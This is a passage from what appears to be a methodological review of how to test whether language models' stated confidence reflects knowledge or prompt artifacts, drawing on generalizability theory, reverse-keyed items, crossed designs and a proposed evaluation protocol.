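These results are limited to two small models and questions with short, checkable answers. On mathematics, the probe still ranked answers usefully but was no longer well calibrated. The experiment with shuffled options showed that the probe also missed errors the model made consistently. Either the activations contain no reliable sign of such errors, or this probe could not find it.

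Sampling agreement offers separate evidence that models hold information they don't report. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models are well calibrated by this measure on open-ended questions. These models had been trained only to predict the next token, so their calibration did not come from training to express confidence.

### Tracing the number to training text

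A model that holds a fairly good estimate may report a worse one because it has learned how people write about confidence without connecting this to what it knows. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to test this by tracing stated confidence back to the training text. Their method, TracVC, needs access to that text, so they mainly used the OLMo models, whose training data is public.

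For each question, the model gives an answer and then a probability between 0 and 1. TracVC searches the training data twice, first for the ten passages that share the most words with the question and answer, then for the ten that share the most with the confidence request and the reported number. If the question is who escaped from Alcatraz, the first search might find an article about the prison, while the second might find text on any subject that mentions confidence and probabilities.

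TracVC then estimates how much each passage influenced the report. It uses gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would have to change to make a given text more probable. If a training passage and the model's reply call for similar changes, training on the passage probably made the reply more likely. The influence score is the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

$$\psi = \frac{g_{\text{passage}} \cdot g_{\text{reply}}}{\lVert g_{\text{passage}} \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{reply}} \rVert}$$

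The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers compare each of the ten content passages with each of the ten confidence passages, for 100 comparisons per question. They divide the number of comparisons in which the content passage scores higher by the number in which the confidence passage does. A ratio above 1 means text about the subject had more influence than text that merely expresses certainty.

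The table gives the ratios over 4,817 questions from five sets. The last column repeats the calculation with the reported number left out of the reply:

| Model | Ratio | Comparisons where content scored higher | Ratio without the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.78 | 44% | 0.75 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.42 | 59% | 1.41 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.16 | 54% | 1.17 |

Text about confidence had somewhat more influence than text about the subject in the largest model, and less in the two smaller ones. Xia and colleagues suggest that a larger model may be more sensitive to superficial patterns of style, but with only three models from two generations, this is little more than a guess. The results for the largest model are also mixed, because text about the subject had a higher average score but came out ahead in fewer comparisons.

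The method also depends heavily on its search, which matches passages by shared words and can miss relevant text that uses different words. The search covers only twenty passages per question from each body of training data. Many passages could belong to both groups, such as a quiz answer that comes with a statement of confidence. Xia and colleagues did not compare their influence scores with those of more precise methods, which require too much computation for models of this size.

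The last column of the table raises a more serious problem. Xia and colleagues take the small differences between the two ratios as a sign that the method is robust. But if removing the reported number hardly changes the ratio, the ratio must depend mostly on the question, the answer and the wording of the request. It may show what kind of text prepares a model to reply to such a request, but it can't show why the model wrote 0.95 instead of 0.70.

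## Experimental designs that separate artifact from knowledge

A researcher can change one possible cause of a confidence number at a time and see whether the number moves, without tracing it back to training text. If the presentation changes while the answer and the model's knowledge stay the same, any systematic movement in the number comes from the presentation. The researcher can also hold the presentation fixed and check whether the number follows what the model knows, which would show that it contains some information about that knowledge. Only an experiment that changes both can show which effect is larger.

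### The same answer, presented differently

To isolate an artifact, a researcher writes a fixed answer into the prompt, as Kim and Kang did, and varies only the order, scale or wording around it. Like a test of option order, the experiment also needs repeated runs of the identical prompt to measure how much results vary between runs. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how much models' results depend on the prompt, ran each altered version of a question only once. Its estimate of the prompt's effect therefore includes any variation between runs, and the paper treats that estimate as an upper bound.

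Experiments that swap the answer itself need a different control. If a model's confidence falls when the right answer replaces its own wrong one, the fall may be due to the new answer being right, or only to its not being the model's own. *Wired for Overconfidence* checked this on a small Qwen model by also substituting a different wrong answer of the same type. Confidence also fell with this substitution, so a fall alone doesn't show that the model's confidence responded to the new answer being right.

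Fixed-answer experiments can't show that a number means anything. A model that reports 95 after every answer passes all of them.

### Changing what the model knows

The opposite design keeps the request the same and varies the model's knowledge, most easily by comparing famous subjects with obscure ones. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used 200 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works. Half were about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views and half were about those with the fewest. Eight models read a document containing a wrong answer, reasoned about the question, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

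Confidence and page views had a correlation of 0.305, but it came entirely from the difference between the famous and obscure halves. The models tended to report 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, page views had no relation to confidence (−0.005). Prior knowledge of the particular fact did correlate with confidence, but only at 0.134, or about 2% of the variance. The misleading document may have weakened this link. Even so, the result shows the main risk in comparing famous with obscure subjects. A model can recognise a famous name without knowing the fact in question, so a researcher who looked only at the difference between the halves would overestimate how well the model's confidence reflects knowledge.

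Another design compares the model's confidence with and without supporting text. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that stated confidence rose significantly when the prompt contained more reliable evidence, although the answers were not always more accurate. This result doesn't show whether the models used the evidence or reacted to signs of authority in it. A useful control is a passage of the same length on the same subject that doesn't contain the answer. If it raises confidence as much as the real passage does, the model is responding to the presence of text rather than to the answer in it.

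A third option is to ask about things that don't exist. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) compared correct answers with fabricated ones in four families of open models and found higher confidence on the fabrications. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected if confidence were unrelated to correctness. Reversing the ranking would give 0.64 to 0.72, so confidence varied with something related to correctness, but in the wrong direction. An obvious possible explanation is that it varied with the kind of question. Questions about invented things also need careful marking, because a model that replies that no such person exists is right and should report high confidence.

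All three methods change the text of the prompt along with the model's knowledge. It would be cleaner to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they have learned a given set of facts, and ask both the same questions. This needs access to the model's training, which most researchers don't have for commercial models.

Unlike comparing right and wrong answers, varying knowledge still works when a model makes no mistakes. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, GPT-5.5 answered every case correctly, but its confidence still varied with the strength of the evidence.

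Models that reason before replying complicate tests that ask for confidence before an attempt. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, before any attempt, whether they could solve various problems. On mathematics, the reasoning models tried to solve the problem first and then reported how it had gone. Their confidence was informative, but it reflected that attempt rather than any prior sense of what they could do.

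### Changing both

The medical study also varied the format of the request, so it is a small example of a crossed design, in which every level of one factor meets every level of the other. It used 45 invented case descriptions in which a patient's memory problems came from either Alzheimer's disease or depression. They varied in how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis, and in whether information was missing or contradictory. GPT-4.1 nano saw each case in three formats:

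| Change | Effect on stated confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence instead of evenly balanced evidence | +15.0 |
| Important information missing | −4.8 |
| Contradictory information | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Options given by name instead of by letter | −3.2 |
| Depression listed first instead of Alzheimer's | −1.7 (not significant) |

The first figure is a simple difference between average scores, and the others are regression estimates. Strong evidence changed confidence about five times as much as the format did. Confidence didn't respond to contradictory information, even though the model most needed to be cautious there. When moderate evidence for Alzheimer's came with contradictory signs of depression, the model was right in 44% of trials but reported 73% confidence.

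The "five times" figure depends on how strong the researcher made the strong evidence and how different the formats were, so it is not a fact about the model. A crossed design compares the effects of particular changes, so those changes should resemble the differences that occur when the model is used.

Crossing wordings with orders doesn't require more model calls, because a researcher can use half as many wordings and put each in both orders. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) compared this crossed design with one that used more wordings in a single order, for models that grade other models' replies. With 64 calls and a Gemma model as the judge, the crossed design detected the effect under study 95.9% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the single-order design. The single-order design also can't measure the effect of order.

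### Dividing up the variance

With more than two or three factors, a list of average effects becomes hard to interpret, and it leaves out something important. An average effect shows how far a format moves the numbers overall, but not whether it changes which answers have the higher numbers. Suppose a model rates two answers in format 1 and then in format 2. In one case format 2 shifts both numbers, and in the other it reorders them:

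| Answer | Format 1 | Format 2, common shift | Format 2, reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 90 |

The common shift lowers the average by 10 points but leaves A ahead of B. The reordering puts B ahead without changing the average.

Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to study errors of measurement in people's test scores, separates these effects. It treats each reading as a sum of parts. For question *q* in order *o* and format *f*, the stated confidence is

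$$X_{qof} = \mu + \nu_q + \nu_o + \nu_f + \nu_{qo} + \nu_{qf} + \nu_{of} + e_{qof}$$

Here *μ* is the overall average. The parts with one subscript are the general tendencies of a question, an order or a format. The part *ν_qf* is the extra amount by which a format raises or lowers a particular question, and this is the part that reorders the answers. The last part collects random variation and anything more complicated. A researcher can estimate the variance of each part, called a variance component, with standard software from a table in which every question appears in every order and format.

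The following figures are invented. Suppose the components for a model's confidence, in squared points on a scale from 0 to 100, are:

| Component | Variance |
|---|---|
| Question | 120 |
| Question × order | 25 |
| Question × format | 80 |
| Residual | 30 |

The question component is signal only in the sense that it stays the same however the question is presented. A single reading includes all four components, so its reliability is 120 / (120 + 25 + 80 + 30) = 120 / 255 = 0.47. Just under half of the variation between questions would remain if the order and format changed.

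Averaging shrinks the other components. With readings from four orders and three formats, the order component is divided by 4, the format component by 3 and the residual by 12:

$$\frac{120}{120 + \frac{25}{4} + \frac{80}{3} + \frac{30}{12}} = \frac{120}{155.4} = 0.77$$

By the same formula, adding formats improves the result more than adding orders. Four orders in one format give 0.56, while three formats in one order give 0.66 with one fewer call. With a single format, even an unlimited number of orders would only reach 120 / 200 = 0.60.

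Repeating the same prompt is the least useful design and the most misleading. If the residual is entirely random variation, two runs of one prompt differ only in that residual, so their confidence numbers would correlate at 225 / 255 = 0.88. Someone who tested the model this way would think the numbers very reliable, although 105 of the 225 units of shared variance come from the order and the format.

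*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the same problem with simulated data in which three models grade the politeness of written requests. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt had a typical reliability of 0.93, but this fell to 0.74 when the calculation counted the choice of model and prompt as sources of error. Using five runs instead of one raised it only to 0.78, while four calls spread over two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88.

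*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studied comparisons between models based on their internal activations and found that differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance. The usual design had a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it to 0.021, while unlimited different prompts would raise it to 0.541. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) applied the theory to people, models, prompt templates and answer formats, and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

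### Shifts common to all questions

The calculation so far leaves out that some orders and formats raise or lower confidence on average. These shifts don't change the ranking if every answer gets the same request, but they change which answers pass a threshold. Suppose the formats in the invented example also differ in their average confidence, with a variance of 60. The reliability for ranking stays at 0.47, but the reliability for the level of a single reading falls to 120 / 315 = 0.38. Averaging over the same twelve readings raises it to 120 / 175.4 = 0.68.

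A shift in confidence that is the same for every answer to a given prompt can also distort a ranking if the ranked answers come from different prompts. If one part of a company's software asks for a percentage and another asks for a label, the difference in format shifts some answers' confidence relative to others'.

These general tendencies are hard to estimate. Kishore's simulation had 120 written requests but only three models, so the 95% interval for how much the models differed in overall severity was wide, from 0.02 to 4.14. The interval for how much they reordered the requests was only 0.13 to 0.19, because all 120 requests contributed to it. Similarly, testing three formats is enough to show whether those formats reorder a model's answers, but not how far a new format would shift all the answers.

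### A stable number can follow the topic

Confidence numbers can be reliable without being a valid measure of knowledge, because the question component includes everything about a question that affects the number in every format, not only the chance of being right.

Suppose a model answers 100 geography questions and 100 law questions. It reports 95 after every geography answer and is right 90 times, and reports 80 after every law answer and is right 50 times. The numbers never change with order or format, so their reliability is perfect. The AUROC is a seemingly respectable 0.74 over all 200 answers, but only 0.5 within each subject. The confidence numbers reflect that law is harder than geography, but they don't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones within either subject.

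Recalibration can inflate the correlation between two confidence measures. In the Qwen2.5 audit by Ghosh and colleagues, stated confidence and the scores of a hidden-state probe had a correlation of 0.086. After the researchers recalibrated both measures separately for each model and question set, the correlation was 0.83. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between the question sets, which recalibration had made both scores reflect.

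A reliable number can also track the model's later behaviour more closely than correctness, as stated confidence did in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. So a researcher has to test whether the number predicts correctness, and whether it does so better than a baseline with no access to the answer. The simplest baseline is a classifier that uses only the words of the question, like the one that often matched the probes in the Qwen2.5 audit. If it predicts the model's errors as well as stated confidence does, the confidence number adds nothing that a user couldn't get from the question.

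A stricter test compares one model's confidence with another's. Moran and Whiting collected yes-or-no confidence judgments from 20 models on six sets of problems and checked, for each pair of models, whether the more confident one was also more likely to succeed. The more confident model had only a slight advantage, which disappeared after they adjusted for the models' overall success rates. On factual questions, the models' judgments largely reflected a shared estimate of which questions were hard, and the models differed in their overall tendency to say yes. The shared estimate matched actual performance mainly on questions where all the models agreed.

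This result counts against self-knowledge, but less clearly against the usefulness of confidence numbers. For someone using only one model, it doesn't matter whether its confidence would have predicted another model's errors equally well. It matters more to someone who sends each question to whichever model is most confident, because that method assumes the numbers reflect differences between the models.

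The strictest test compares a model's confidence in different answers to the same question, which holds topic and difficulty constant. *B-score* (2025) asked models the same questions 30 times and found that their stated confidence was nearly constant across the different answers they gave. This agrees with Kim and Kang's results for plausible wrong answers.

### Split ballots

Survey researchers often use a split-ballot experiment, in which a random half of the respondents get one version of a question and the rest get another. The Gallup experiments on option order used this design. The random split is necessary because a person who has answered one version will remember it when answering the other.

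A model in a new conversation has no such memory, so it can answer both versions of every question, which gives a more precise estimate than splitting the questions between formats. With the invented variances above, 400 readings split between two formats, each with its own 200 questions, would estimate the average shift with a standard error of 1.6 points. Using the 400 readings to ask 200 questions in both formats would reduce the standard error to about 1.05 points. Split ballots are still the right choice for a product that remembers earlier conversations.

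Their main limitation is that they measure only the common shift. No question appears in both versions, so nobody can tell whether changing the format reordered the answers.

### Several traits and several methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) addresses the problem that two measurements may agree because they use the same method. It proposes measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Measurements of one trait by two methods should correlate strongly, and more strongly than measurements of two different traits by one method. If the same-method correlations are higher, the method is driving the scores.

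For confidence, a model could rate two traits, the chance that an answer is right and how interesting the question is, using both numbers and labels for each. Suppose the confidence numbers correlate at 0.3 with the confidence labels but at 0.6 with the interest numbers. The confidence numbers would then depend more on how the model uses numbers in general than on its confidence. The Qwen2.5 audit covers only half of this design, because it compared three confidence formats but had no second trait.

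*EviDial* (2026) applied the method to model judgments about nine symptoms of depression under five protocols. As desired, the average correlation was higher for the same symptom under different protocols (0.738) than for different symptoms under the same protocol (0.309). But these averages combine quite different results for the two languages, 0.84 and 0.51 in the Chinese data and 0.55 and 0.05 in the English data.

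The matrix can't detect an error that all the methods share. If a model is overconfident about law in numbers, labels and bets alike, the methods will agree. The choice of traits also matters, because some traits ought to be related whatever the method. Confidence and perceived difficulty are one such pair, so a strong correlation between them would be weak evidence of a method effect.

### Reverse-keyed items

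Personality questionnaires often include pairs such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who tends to agree with everything agrees with both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used such items on 56 models. They describe the response of model *i* to item *j* as

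$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where *m* is the middle of the scale, *θ* is the trait, *b* is the model's bias towards one end, and *ε* is noise. The key *k* is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reversed ones, so reversing an item flips the effect of the trait but not that of the bias. If traits account for most of the differences between respondents, average responses to ordinary and reversed items will have a negative correlation. If bias does, the correlation will be positive.

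The correlations for the five main personality traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the models. The researchers calculated that bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of those between people. Five of the models gave the same number to all 300 items.

They also tested 24 measures of attitudes to risk. Across all 29 measures, the more evenly a questionnaire mixed ordinary and reversed items, the less consistent the models' responses were (correlation −0.95). Questionnaires with almost no reversed items had reliabilities of 0.85 to 0.96 by the usual statistic, because a model that tends to pick high numbers picks them for every item. On balanced questionnaires, consistency fell to about zero.

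To apply this to confidence, a researcher can ask in separate conversations for the chance that an answer is right (*R*) and the chance that it is wrong (*W*), both as percentages. The two parts are then

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{R + (100 - W)}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{bias} = \frac{R + W - 100}{2}$$

If a model reports 90 for the original request and 30 for the reversed one, its corrected confidence is 80, the average of 90 and 100 − 30, and its bias is 10. A model that reports 95 for both has a corrected confidence of 50 and a bias of 45. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues used a reversed request on trivia answers, and the ranking stayed mostly the same, so strong models evidently do more than repeat one number.

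The 81% to 90% range should not be applied to confidence numbers, because it describes differences between models on questions about personality and risk, whereas a user of confidence numbers needs to compare answers from one model. Reverse-keying also can't detect ordinary overconfidence. An overconfident model can report a 95% chance that its answer is right and a 5% chance that it is wrong. Those numbers are consistent, but 95% may still be too high.

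### Requests with no content

A related design removes the question and measures the model's probabilities anyway. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 "N/A" in place of the text to classify. A model without bias should then give every label the same probability. When GPT-3 didn't, they divided each label's probability on real texts by its probability on "N/A" and rescaled the results to add up to 1. For example, if the labels are "positive" and "negative", and "positive" gets 0.7 on "N/A" and 0.8 on a real review, its corrected probability is (0.8/0.7) / (0.8/0.7 + 0.2/0.3) = 0.63.

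To test for a default confidence number, a researcher could replace both the question and the answer with placeholders and ask the model how confident it is. A report of 90 would be good evidence of a default. It would be a poor basis for correcting other reports, because no confidence number is right when there is no real question or answer. Subtracting the same default from every report would also leave their ranking unchanged. The model may also treat an empty question differently from a hard one, because an empty question is an unusual input.

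The model's confidence in competing answers provides a separate baseline for each question. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) had Qwen3-8B judge several answers to a question, only one of which could be right, and added up the probabilities it gave them. The total often exceeded 1 and tended to be higher on questions the model had got wrong. A model that gives high probabilities to almost any answer probably lacks the knowledge to identify the right one. Dividing an answer's confidence by the total partly corrects for this tendency, but not for high confidence in a single wrong answer.

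### What averaging over prompts can repair

Averaging is an obvious way to reduce the effects of order and wording, and it works as the formula predicts for random variation and reordering. It also cancels a constant preference for a position if every option appears equally often in each position.

The gain in usefulness is smaller than the gain in reliability. By a standard result in test theory, unreliable readings weaken a correlation by the square root of their reliability:

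$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{stable}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

If the stable part of a model's confidence has a correlation of 0.40 with being right, one reading in the invented example would have a correlation of 0.40 × √0.47 = 0.27, and the average of twelve would have 0.35. Averaging more readings could not raise the correlation above 0.40. Sampling twelve answers and measuring their agreement takes about as much compute as those twelve readings, so averaging over prompts is worthwhile only if it separates right answers from wrong ones better than sampling agreement does.

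Averaging does not remove an error that every prompt shares. Kishore built such an error into the simulation by making the models' grades rise with text length by 0.23 points per standard deviation more than human grades did. The average over four prompts and three models still had a reliability of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the human grades. The error was not visible in any measure of reliability or agreement, but it was immediately clear in a separate check on length. Averaging is also unlikely to remove overconfidence or a tendency to follow the topic.

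The versions also have to measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompt variants as interchangeable only if they share the same task, content, answer format and level of reasoning. By that standard, a researcher may average over paraphrases but should report results for percentages and labels separately. The invented example uses a looser standard, since it treats three formats as a sample of all the formats someone might reasonably use. That is a sensible way to find out how much a result depends on format, but it is less sensible for a user who needs only one format and should choose the one in which confidence best predicts correctness.

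The readings must also come from separate calls. Five estimates in one reply are not independent, because the model can see the earlier ones as it writes the later ones. When Jhang asked models to give weights along with five estimates of a probability, three measures of error rose by 2.1 to 3.9 points. Averaging the estimates with those weights instead of equally changed the same measures by less than 0.1 points.

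### A minimal protocol

A test of one model could use 600 multiple-choice questions with four options each, half about well-known subjects and half about obscure ones, with the same sentence patterns in both halves. They should be hard enough for the model to get about 200 wrong, and someone should check the answer key by hand. The model first answers each question once. All ratings then take place in new conversations, with the rated answer written into the prompt in the same way each time:

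| Part | Conditions | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed ratings of the model's answer | 600 questions × 4 orders × 3 formats × 2 repeats | 14,400 |
| Ratings of the other three options | 600 questions × 3 options, one order and format | 1,800 |
| Supporting text, rating the correct option | 100 obscure questions × 3 texts × 3 formats | 900 |

The model states its confidence in three formats: the percentage chance of being right, the percentage chance of being wrong, and a choice from five labels. Cyclic rotation produces the four orders. Each question appears with no added text, with a passage that contains the answer, and with a passage of the same length that doesn't. The repeats are unnecessary for a model that runs without randomness.

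The researcher estimates the variance components from the first part and reports the average shift between formats. The researcher then reports the AUROC for a single reading and for the average of all readings, both over all the questions and within each half. The baseline is a word-only classifier trained on some of the questions and tested on the rest. With 400 right answers and 200 wrong ones, an AUROC near 0.7 has a margin of error of about 0.04, and a lead over the baseline must be at least about 0.05 to be statistically significant.

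| Measure | Result that favours knowledge | Result that favours artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Variance components | Question larger than question × order and question × format together | Question smaller |
| AUROC compared with the word-only baseline | At least 0.05 higher | No higher |
| AUROC within each half | Clearly above 0.5 in both | About 0.5 |
| Four options of one question | Correct option usually rated highest | Little difference between options |
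| Supporting text | Confidence rises more with the passage that contains the answer | Both passages have the same effect |

The cut-offs are matters of judgment and are best fixed before collecting the data. Passing the first row is not enough, because the invented example would pass it, with 120 against 105, even if its stable part had nothing to do with being right. A model that always reports 95 has no variance to divide, but it fails the second row. A model that passes the first row but fails the next two has a stable number that follows the kind of question. That number could help a user whose questions vary widely, but not one who always asks about the same thing.
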